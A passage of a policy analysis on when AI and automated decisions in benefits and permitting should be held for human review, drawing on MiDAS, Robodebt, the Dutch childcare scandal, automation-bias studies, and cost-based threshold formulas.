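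Other delays arise outside the permit office. Gabriel and Kung found that projects needing a new underground power circuit took 69 days longer to approve and 176 days longer to build. If a city relaxed its plan checks to get those homes finished sooner, it could accept more risk while builders still waited for electricity.

### Defects that outlast the delay

If a reviewer holds a sound plan for two weeks, the harm mostly ends soon after the permit arrives, unless the builder has given up. But a building with a serious defect may stand for decades. If its walls are so close to the neighbouring house that a fire could spread between them, moving them later could cost more than a delay would have, and a fire could kill people before that happens.

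The mistakes in Seattle's applications were not all trivial. Of the applications the city sampled for building-code errors, 44 percent had a problem with smoke alarms, and the same share had one with carbon monoxide alarms. In 28 percent, part of a building without sprinklers was too close to the property line or lacked the required fire protection. A builder can add a missing alarm cheaply at almost any stage, but can move a wall cheaply only before it is built.

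CivCheck's 91.7 percent agreement rate is very weak evidence about structural safety, because only two of its 67 plan-review checks were classed as structural, one on design criteria and one on foundation drainage. Structural reviewers were also more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering. The city did not say which corrections the tool missed, so they could have concerned fire hazards or slightly narrow hallways. Staff also carried out their normal reviews, so the test did not cause any defect to reach a building.

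Keeping a human check on structure and fire safety while relaxing other checks would avoid some of this risk. Cities can sort projects by risk without AI. Pittsburgh, for example, is planning a "fast lane" for low-risk projects (Kushner, 2026, *Pittsburgh eyes quicker permitting with virtual inspections and a ‘fast lane’*).

Suppose a structural review delays 1,000 homes by two weeks each. Together, the future residents lose about 38 years of housing, worth roughly $1.2 million at a rent of $2,500 a month. Preventing one collapse could justify that loss, unless site inspectors would have caught the same defects before anyone moved in.

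Delay also carries safety risks, because people waiting for a new home may be living in an overcrowded flat, an old building or a car. After the fires, California allowed houses to be rebuilt to an older standard so that families could go home sooner. It let owners whose homes met the 2019 building code reuse their approved plans, and it exempted rebuilds from the new codes due to take effect in January 2026.

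## What human review prevents, and how often it works

Public agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to decide that people owed money or had committed fraud. Many of these people had done nothing wrong, and some learned of the decision only when the agency demanded payment. These cases are the best argument for a strict gate, because a reviewer with time to read the files could have prevented much of the harm.

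### Michigan's automated accusations

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that searched its records for fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency also laid off about a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

MiDAS looked for mismatches between records of a claimant's income. It spread earnings evenly over each quarter, which could make honest people look dishonest. For example, a claimant might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lose the job. MiDAS would treat that as $400 a week for all 13 weeks, so the claimant's truthful reports of earning nothing in the other nine weeks would look false.

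When MiDAS found a mismatch, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The search went back six years, so many people no longer used their accounts. The agency sent no email or letter telling them to check them. If nobody replied, MiDAS automatically recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

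Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. The state's Auditor General reviewed over 22,000 of the findings and concluded that 93 percent of those, more than 20,000, did not involve fraud. Gilman gives two figures for the number of people who went bankrupt, over 1,000 and over 11,000, from different sources.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between records cannot show. Nobody at the agency checked whether a claimant had lied, made a mistake or reported everything correctly. Because 93 percent of the findings were wrong, an official who read ten files at random would have found about nine false accusations on average.

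Judges who heard appeals in MiDAS cases complained repeatedly, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". But they could only clear individual claimants, and had no power to shut the system down. By 2014 there were enough of these cases to alert the agency, but it kept MiDAS running until 2015.

In 2017, Michigan refunded $20.8 million and passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings. It later agreed to settle two class actions for $20 million and $55 million, though the larger settlement still needed final approval in April 2025. Two of the private contractors paid a total of $180,000.

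### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made a similar averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Its government compared benefit payments with annual tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half therefore seemed to have earned income while claiming. Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, but under the Robodebt scheme the government sent debt notices without that check and left people to prove they owed nothing.

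Gilman reports that about 526,000 people, roughly one in 50 Australians, received an illegitimate debt notice between 2016 and 2019. Some took out loans or used up their retirement savings to pay, and there were at least three known suicides. The government ended the scheme in November 2019 after a court challenge, and in May 2020 it promised refunds to more than 380,000 people.

Compensation for robodebt victims was still under way in 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people were due compensation exempt from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*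 (2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority adopted an algorithm to estimate which childcare benefit claims were likely to be fraudulent. The algorithm associated low incomes and ethnic minority backgrounds with a higher risk, partly by using data on dual nationality. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded repayments and fines, often of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence was missing.

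The Dutch government could not show wrongful intent in 94 percent of cases. More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into foster care. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Gilman puts the promised compensation at up to €30,000 and notes that victims' debts grew while they waited for it.

Unlike MiDAS, the Dutch system included a human check, which was a gate of sorts, but it failed to protect the parents whose claims went through it. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that officials reviewed the claims with high risk scores, but nobody told them why a score was high.

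### Does an AI that only approves need the same gate?

All three systems took money from people or accused them of wrongdoing. Their failures are a strong argument for putting a strict gate on any automated refusal, cut or accusation.

They are a much weaker argument for holding approvals. An AI that can only approve, like one Wisconsin used for unemployment claims, cannot accuse anyone of fraud, and its mistakes mostly cost the public money.

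Wrong approvals can still hurt claimants, because an agency may later demand the money back. Both MiDAS and Robodebt were attempts to recover supposed overpayments. Automated approvals could also attract identity thieves like those who targeted California. Gilman, who criticizes fraud algorithms, accepts that this threat is real and cites a federal estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. It may therefore make sense to hold an approval until someone has confirmed the applicant's identity, even if a second eligibility check would not be worth the wait.

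### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A gate prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises a wrong decision and changes it. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other information suggests it is wrong. A reviewer may follow a bad recommendation or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Medicine provides some of the clearest measurements, though reading a scan is very different from checking a benefits claim. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced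 classified only about 20 percent correctly, and even the most experienced only about 45 percent.

Fraud findings at a Michigan benefits agency allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without staff. The state later re-examined about 62,800 findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. About 85 percent of the findings that the computer made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which staff had some involvement. Staff may have worked on different sorts of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. If it does, human review prevented many false accusations but still let thousands through.

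In three Dutch experiments with about 2,850 people in total, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that overreliance on advice may not be specific to algorithms. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. These results do not mean that participants were good at spotting bad advice.

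Time pressure probably makes review worse. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that human overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Nevada has planned an AI tool that would read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment appeals and recommend a decision. The tool reportedly cuts the time for a decision from several hours to five minutes (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*). State officials stress that a human referee reviews every recommendation. But a referee who spends only five minutes on a case cannot read a long transcript, and so has little chance of noticing what the AI overlooked in it.

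Some reviewers instead trust the software too little. Connecticut introduced software that prepared food assistance renewals for caseworkers and marked the ones that needed no further check. Ho and colleagues report that the average time to a decision rose. Officials thought caseworkers were repeating the software's work because poor training had left them suspicious of it.

Human reviewers can also be corrupt. In Ohio, a subcontractor who could remove fraud flags from unemployment claims did so as an illegal sideline and advertised the service on Instagram.

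### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments require human oversight of their algorithms. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. The paper argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

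Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that often underestimates how much home care disabled people need. Rather than defend the tool's accuracy, the agency can say that a nurse makes the final decision. If the nurse then approves nearly everything the tool suggests, patients get the same inadequate care they would have received without a reviewer, and the agency and the vendor can blame the nurse. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

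This is a serious objection to using a human signature as a safeguard without testing it. It is a weaker argument against having review at all, since Michigan's results were much worse when the computer decided alone. Green's demand for evidence could also apply to an agency's existing gate. If reviewers change almost none of the decisions they see, the agency should find out whether the AI is nearly always right or the reviewers have stopped checking.

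### Conditions for useful review

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, whose report the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub published in 2025, set out conditions that would give reviewers a better chance:

- Reviewers need enough time for each case, so an agency must add staff as the number of automated decisions grows. It should not reward them for speed.
- They need the power to overrule the AI completely. A nurse who can adjust a care allowance only by a small margin can't correct a large mistake.
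- They should see what the applicant originally submitted as well as the AI's summary of it, along with the reasons for the AI's decision and its known weaknesses.
- Managers should track how often reviewers overrule the AI and investigate if the rate suddenly drops.

The report cites an experiment in which wrong AI advice influenced people less if they had already made their own judgment. An agency could hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision, although this would slow each review and could lengthen the queue.

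If a tool regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should fix the tool rather than ask reviewers to correct each case, which wastes their time and will miss some patients. Similarly, correcting the income formula in Michigan would have prevented many false accusations.

These conditions are sensible, but nobody has shown how much each one helps. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not settle which forms of oversight are suitable for benefits agencies or what training the reviewers need.

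### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The EU adopted the rule in 2016, before the Dutch scandal became widely known, so the scandal helps justify the rule but did not inspire it.

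The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by adding a token human check. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A benefits agency could face the same argument if its staff almost always followed an AI's recommendation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the quality of review. It covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December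 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not directly bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance, so it would not have stopped MiDAS.

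### Merit staffing, a protection that can also cause delay

State benefits agencies face a much older restriction. In 1939, Congress required states to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit, after reports that political appointees were incompetent and payments were arriving weeks late. The rule was therefore partly meant to reduce delays.

Ho and colleagues, writing in the *Administrative Law Review*, describe how this hiring rule became a limit on automation. In January 2021 the US Department of Labor told states that only merit staff may advise claimants on their eligibility, analyse the facts of a claim to decide it, or make the decision. It also banned automated findings of fraud or overpayment, probably in response to failures like Michigan's. But the department's 2012 handbook allows states to automate some decisions when the "facts must lead to only one conclusion", so states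 can't be sure what they may automate.

Food assistance has a similar rule. A study commissioned by the federal government interpreted it as requiring a merit employee to make the final decision on every case. Under that interpretation, automation can shorten each task but not reduce the number of tasks.

Merit staffing protects applicants because the state hires the people who handle their claims for their ability and shields them from political pressure. In an emergency, it can also leave applicants waiting. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. States had to choose between missing federal payment deadlines and using automation that might break the staffing rules.

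Ho and colleagues also doubt that a final human signature helps much. It comes too late to fix a badly designed system, and it leaves staff checking decisions they may not be able to explain. Human decisions are not always a high standard to match, either. In 2023, nearly half of food assistance denials were improper or came without adequate notice, though some of those applicants may have been ineligible anyway.

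One proposal would allow automation wherever testing shows that staff who use a tool make better decisions than staff who work alone. Merit employees would help design and test the tool, check random samples of its decisions, and handle difficult cases and appeals. In the proposal's hypothetical example, staff make errors 15 percent of the time with a fraud detection tool and 25 percent of the time without it.

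That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it stretches the Department of Labor's wording. A tool can be more accurate on average even when the facts of a particular claim support two conclusions, and better average accuracy doesn't help the person it wrongly accuses. The case for relaxing the rule is therefore stronger for approvals than for accusations, where a mistake can lead to bankruptcy.

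### Errors caught, minus errors added

Reviewers sometimes turn a correct decision into a wrong one, so counting the mistakes they catch overstates what a gate achieves. A better measure is the net number of errors removed per case reviewed:

net errors removed per case = *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *s*

Here *p* is the share of held cases that the AI got wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *s* is the share of the AI's correct decisions in held cases that reviewers change to wrong ones.

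In the earlier example, an agency's AI was about to approve 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. The agency's gate held 200 of the applications for human review, including 40 of the wrong ones. A stricter gate held another 200 but caught only 8 more errors. We will assume that reviewers wrongly overturn 5 percent of the correct approvals they see.

| Share of AI errors that reviewers correct | Effect of reviewing the first 200 cases | Effect of reviewing the next 200 cases |
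|---|---|---|
| 20% | No net change | 8 more errors |
| 45% | 10 fewer errors | 6 more errors |
| 80% | 24 fewer errors | 3 more errors |
| 100% | 32 fewer errors | 2 more errors |

The first two rows use the rates at which the least and most experienced radiologists answered correctly despite a wrong suggestion. If reviewers performed like the least experienced group, the original gate would not reduce the total number of errors, and 160 people with sound claims would have to wait. The stricter gate would add errors overall even if reviewers caught every mistake, because they would introduce errors into about 10 of the 192 extra sound cases while correcting only 8 wrong ones.

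The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which is an assumption. If reviewers introduced errors into only 1 percent of sound cases and corrected 45 percent of errors, reviewing the second 200 would remove about two errors on balance. With the same correction rate but the original 5 percent, review would remove more errors than it added only if the AI had got more than one in ten of the held cases wrong.

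## How to set the threshold

To choose a threshold, an agency has to put wrong approvals, wrong refusals, reviewers' time and delay on one scale. It can then compare the expected loss from releasing a case with the expected loss from holding it. An agency that only counts errors gives wrong approvals and wrong refusals the same weight and leaves out the delay.

### A rule for approvals

Suppose an AI system is about to approve an application. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant is eligible, *F* the cost of a wrong approval, *r* the cost of a review, *d* the holding cost per day and *T* the wait in days. If the gate releases the case, the only risk is that the approval was wrong:

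cost of releasing = (1 − *p*) × *F*

If the gate holds the case, the agency pays for a review and an eligible applicant waits. Assuming that reviewers are always right, nothing else goes wrong:

cost of holding = *r* + *p* × *d* × *T*

Releasing is cheaper when

*p* > (*F* − *r*) / (*F* + *dT*)

Take a benefit where a wrong approval costs $2,000, a review costs $40 and each day of waiting costs an eligible applicant $15. If reviews take one day, the gate should release without review only cases that are more than 97.3 percent likely to be sound. If they take 20 days, the threshold falls to 85.2 percent, and if they take 60 days it falls to 67.6 percent.

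With a 60-day wait, the agency should pay some applicants who have nearly a one in three chance of being ineligible. Paying them is better than making them wait, but much worse than reviewing them quickly. For an applicant with an 80 percent chance of being eligible, the average cost is $400 if the agency pays without review, $760 if it holds the case for 60 days, and $52 if it holds the case for one day. An agency in this position would gain more from paying its reviewers overtime than from adjusting its threshold.

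The same formula gives the longest justifiable wait for a case. At 80 percent the limit is 30 days, at 90 percent about 12, and at 95 percent about four. Above 98 percent, even an instant review would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

The formula counts the wait only for eligible applicants, although waiting can also harm people whose cases the gate correctly held. If everyone's wait counts equally, the 20-day threshold falls slightly, to 83 percent.

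A constant cost per day is also too simple, because delay can cost a household more per day once its savings run out. Suppose each day costs $5 for the first two weeks and $40 after that. If everyone waits 20 days, the threshold should be about 85 percent. If half wait five days and half wait 35, the average is still 20 days, but the threshold should be about 79 percent. An agency that put its average wait into the formula would therefore hold too many cases.

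For an automated refusal, *p* is the chance that the refusal is correct and *F* is the harm of wrongly refusing someone. If payments continue during the review, waiting does the applicant little harm, so the threshold should be very high. This is consistent with the argument for strict gates on refusals and accusations.

### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers catch only a share *c* of wrong approvals, a hold prevents less harm. If they also refuse a share *s* of eligible applicants, at a cost of *G* each, a hold does some harm of its own. The rule becomes:

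*p* > (*cF* − *r*) / (*cF* + *dT* + *sG*)

The table uses the same costs as before, with *G* set at $3,000.

| Wait | Reviewers are always right | They catch half of wrong approvals | They also refuse 5% of eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.973 | 0.946 | 0.824 |
| 20 days | 0.852 | 0.738 | 0.662 |
| 60 days | 0.676 | 0.505 | 0.468 |

An agency with weak reviewers should hold fewer cases, because holding a case only helps if a reviewer then finds the mistake. If reviewers caught just 2 percent of wrong approvals, a review would cost as much as the losses it could prevent, and the gate should not hold any cases.

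### Mistakes that are hard to undo

*F* depends on how long a mistake lasts, so good checks after approval can justify a much lower threshold. If a benefit pays $500 a month and the agency usually notices a wrong approval after four months, *F* is $2,000. If the agency checks every new claim after the first payment and can stop later payments, *F* is $500, and the 20-day threshold falls from 85 percent to 58 percent.

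A fire hazard built into a house is harder to fix. If *F* is $200,000, the threshold is 99.8 percent with a 20-day wait and still 99.5 percent with a 60-day wait. When a mistake is that expensive, almost no plausible delay justifies skipping an effective check.

Delay can also do permanent damage, so an agency that counts only its own irreversible mistakes will set the threshold too high. Suppose a 20-day hold gives an eligible tenant a 5 percent chance of losing their home, and that loss costs $10,000. This adds $500 to the expected cost of holding the case and lowers the threshold for the $2,000 benefit from 85 percent to 70 percent.

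### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule requires the true chance that an applicant is eligible, but an AI system supplies only a score. The score is well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the applicants who score 0.9 are eligible.

If a score above the threshold really means only 80 percent, a gate with a 20-day wait will release cases it should hold, at an extra cost of about $120 each. If a score of 0.8 really means 90 percent, the gate will hold cases it should release, at an extra cost of about $110 each. Applicants lose most of the money in the second case, so the agency is less likely to notice.

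A model's confidence score can greatly overstate its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. On medical exam questions where all 20 answers agreed, the larger model they tested was right 79 percent of the time and a smaller one 68 percent. A gate that treated full agreement as certainty would have released all of these answers, including the wrong ones.

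A score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose that, among applicants who score 0.9, 80 percent have regular salaries and 20 percent have irregular earnings. If 95 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second are eligible, the average is 90 percent, which matches the score, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Detecting this requires an audit that follows up both released and held cases.

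### Counting everyone else's wait

So far, *T* has covered only the wait of the person whose case is held. Each referral also delays the cases behind it, and in a busy office those delays can cause most of the harm.

In the small office described earlier, with 9.5 referrals a week, one extra case adds about 40 weeks of waiting across the queue. The table gives the thresholds based on these figures, using the same costs as before and counting everyone's wait equally.

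| Referrals per week | Average time for one case | Total waiting added by one more case | Threshold counting only that case's wait | Threshold counting everyone's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 40 weeks | 0.88 | Refer nothing more |

In the last row, one more referral adds about $4,200 in waiting costs, more than twice the cost of a wrong approval. The office should stop referring cases until the queue shrinks, even when an applicant is probably ineligible. In practice, finding more reviewers would be better.

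Saketos and colleagues derive a rule that does this continuously for a language model that can refer questions to an expert. A wrong answer costs *c*, the answer has a chance *h* of being right, and *M* is the cost of one more referral. *M* includes the expert's time and the expected increase in all future waiting costs, so it rises with the number of questions already in the queue. The model should refer a question when the expected cost of an error is greater than *M*:

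*c* × (1 − *h*) > *M*, or equivalently *h* < 1 − *M*/*c*

If an error costs $2,000 and another referral costs $300, the model should refer any answer that is less than 85 percent likely to be right. If the queue grows until another referral costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

*Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI drafts, similarly finds that a review is worthwhile only if the risk of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold rises with the harm done by keeping other cases waiting during the review. In the model, busy reviewers should also spend less time on each draft they check. This could be risky for benefits claims, because hurried reviewers may miss more mistakes.

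Saketos and colleagues also simulated how the results depend on how harmful it is to wait. In this simulation, the expert had a 50 percent chance of finishing a question in each round, and the model alone would have been right 68 percent of the time.

| Cost of one round's wait, as a share of the cost of an error | Average number waiting | Share referred | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.8 | 50% | 91% |
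| 2.5% | 1.0 | 45% | 89% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 44% | 89% |
| 25% | 0.23 | 23% | 81% |

Between the first and third rows, the queue shrinks by nearly three quarters while accuracy falls by less than three percentage points. Shortening the queue further reduces accuracy by much more. If a benefits agency faced a similar pattern, it could shorten a long queue considerably by releasing only its least doubtful cases, or by holding cases only when reviewers were free.

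### Learning which cases to trust

The rule requires knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. A new system has no such record, and the record grows only from the cases the system refers, because nobody checks the others. Each result arrives only after the case has gone through the queue.

Saketos and colleagues propose a learning method, KL-PBD, that starts with pessimistic estimates of accuracy. For each confidence level, it records how many reviewed answers were right, then applies the threshold rule using the lowest accuracy that is statistically plausible given that record. In a run of 100,000 questions, a level where 18 out of 20 reviewed answers were right would count as about 34 percent accurate. With 180 out of 200 right, it would count as about 75 percent accurate. The method therefore refers many questions at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

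A more obvious method, using the observed average (90 percent in both cases), can fail when a few lucky answers early on push the average above the threshold. The system then stops referring answers at that level, so it gets no more feedback that could reveal the mistake.

The researchers tested both methods on school maths problems, harder maths problems and medical exam questions. They measured each method's extra penalty compared with an ideal policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. A penalty of 1 equals one wrong answer. The results below are for the larger of their two main models, after 100,000 questions.

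| Method | School maths | Harder maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Using the observed average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Trusting the confidence score | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learning cautiously but ignoring the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

The less cautious version did best on all three. Trusting the score worked better than the standard version on the harder maths problems, where the score was informative, but did very badly on the medical questions, where the score was nearly useless. An agency that has not checked its scores cannot know whether they are informative or nearly useless.

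These tests used question-answering data, not cases from a public service. In one run, when seven of the queue's eight places were filled, the method was still referring answers at confidence levels with 20 or fewer reviewed examples. In a benefits office, this pessimism could be unfair to people with rare circumstances, whose cases might be held most often because the system had seen few like them.

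### Social Security's hold on phone claims

The US Social Security Administration's hold on phone claims, mentioned earlier, illustrates the calculation with real numbers. It was a gate on people, since an anti-fraud tool screened claims that would otherwise have gone straight to staff. According to AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone*, the hold ran from 14 April to 17 May 2025.

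Press reports said the tool had found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims. Stephen Evangelista, the Social Security Administration's deputy commissioner for operations, wrote in an internal memo, *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025), that none of the flagged cases had so far shown a high probability of fraud and that the hold had produced "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud".

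The hold causes up to 165,000 days of waiting for each suspected fraud, which would cost about $2.5 million at $15 a day. A thief who collected $2,000 a month for two years would take $48,000, so on these assumptions the delay costs about 50 times as much as the fraud would have. The hold would break even only if a day's wait cost less than 30 cents. Some retirees may lose almost nothing by waiting, because they apply before they stop work, but others need the money at once.

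A narrower hold might have been reasonable, but it would have required a faster tool, because the agency was holding every claim to give the tool time to run. Holding only the flagged claims, at most 1,100, for three days and spending $40 to review each would have cost about $94,000, roughly what the two frauds would have taken. Evangelista instead proposed dropping the hold, flagging only the most suspicious claims, and sending a specialist unit any claims flagged after they had been decided. The agency approved the change within a week.

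Besides the three-day delay, the memo reported a 25 percent slowdown in retirement claims and said that field offices were completing fewer of them overall. But the hold did not cause the whole backlog. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* reported more than 140,000 unprocessed retirement claims that were over 60 days old, which in mid-May meant they had arrived before the hold began. AARP also points to a rise in retirements, a new law that made more people eligible and the departure of more than 3,000 staff. A union president told AARP that the hold was a factor, but that the biggest problem was a lack of employees.

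#### The agency's defence

The agency replied that its fraud tools had saved an estimated $19.9 million. Nextgov/FCW reported that this figure came from a separate check on people who phoned to change the bank account that receives their benefits. The check flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers between 29 March and 26 April. Up to 72 percent of the people flagged did not try again, which a spokesperson called a strong indicator that many of the attempts were not legitimate.

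Giving up after a failed security check is some evidence of fraud, since a thief has good reason not to try again. But an elderly person who cannot get a code online or travel to an office also has good reason to give up, and the agency did not show how many of each there were. At least 28 percent, about 5,600 people, tried again, and many of them were probably genuine. However much the check on bank details saved, those savings do not justify the hold on new claims.

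Some officials also badly misjudged how common fraud was. *DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration's calls were 'fraudulent'* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the agency found about 40 percent of bank-detail fraud involved a phone call. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, instead said that 40 percent of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. If 100,000 people call and 1,000 frauds take place, 400 of them by phone, only 0.4 percent of the calls are fraudulent.

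An official who believed the 40 percent figure would put the chance that a caller was genuine at 60 percent. With the costs used earlier, that would justify even a 60-day hold, whereas a 99.6 percent chance would not justify a hold of any length.

Nobody measured how many frauds the hold deterred. To justify $5 million worth of waiting, it would have had to deter about 100 frauds of $48,000 each. That is possible, but the agency kept screening phone claims after it dropped the hold, so any thieves deterred by screening alone should not count in the hold's favour.

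### Error limits for new drugs

Drug regulators face a similar choice, because a strict test keeps out useless drugs but also delays or rejects good ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires that an ineffective drug have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

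They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Taking a useless drug with side effects costs each patient 0.07, whatever the disease. Missing out on a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted by how bad the condition is, so a year with mild anaemia counts for only 0.005. The model also includes the harm of delay. Each extra patient in each half of a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone, which does 0.004 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each half, delay therefore does 4 percent as much harm as rejection. The researchers assumed that half of all candidate drugs work, and looked for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least expected harm.

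| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives limits of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual limit is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

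A single threshold for an AI gate is unlikely to suit every service. A city could reasonably hold a larger share of doubtful applications for parking permits than for emergency housing.

The exact limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best limit would rise from 27.9 percent to 51.2 percent if 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50 percent. An agency that knows only roughly how many of its applicants are eligible should expect its ideal threshold to be uncertain too.

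The FDA has since moved a little in this direction. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes setting a trial's pass mark to minimise expected loss, counting both the approval of useless drugs and the rejection of good ones. The pass mark can also depend on how serious the disease is. The guidance is not binding, and 2.5 percent remains the usual pass mark for conventional trials.

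#### Thresholds change who applies

These calculations treat the share of good candidates as fixed, but a lax test can attract bad ones. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines this problem for drug companies, assuming that final-stage trials cost $50 million. If a useless drug has a 0.5 percent chance of approval and would earn $100 billion if approved, the trial would bring in $500 million on average, so a company might run it anyway. If the drug would earn $1 billion, the trial would bring in only $5 million on average, and few companies would run it. The regulator can therefore set a looser limit for less profitable drugs.

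Benefit fraud is a harder case because a false claim costs so little to make. If a thief can file one for $10 and collect $2,000, the gate has to stop more than 99.5 percent of false claims to make fraud unprofitable. A slightly stricter eligibility threshold would barely affect that thief but could delay many honest applicants. A quick identity check that makes each false claim more expensive to file is probably a better deterrent.

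### Objections to pricing delay

Some people will object to putting a number on these harms at all. In drug approval, the patients who might take a useless drug are largely the same people who might miss out on a good one, but at a benefits office, one person waits and someone else is harmed by the mistakes. It may seem wrong to let the sum of thousands of people's minor inconveniences outweigh the ruin of one victim of identity theft. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge this difficulty, which they describe as weighing small benefits for many against devastating consequences for a few.

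The objection can sometimes favour a looser gate. If a wrong approval costs $2,000 of public money, each taxpayer loses a tiny fraction of a cent, while a false block could make one family lose its home. Someone who refuses to let many tiny losses outweigh one terrible loss should want a looser gate in that case. The objection supports a strict gate when a wrong approval could devastate a particular person, as with a stolen identity or a fire hazard.

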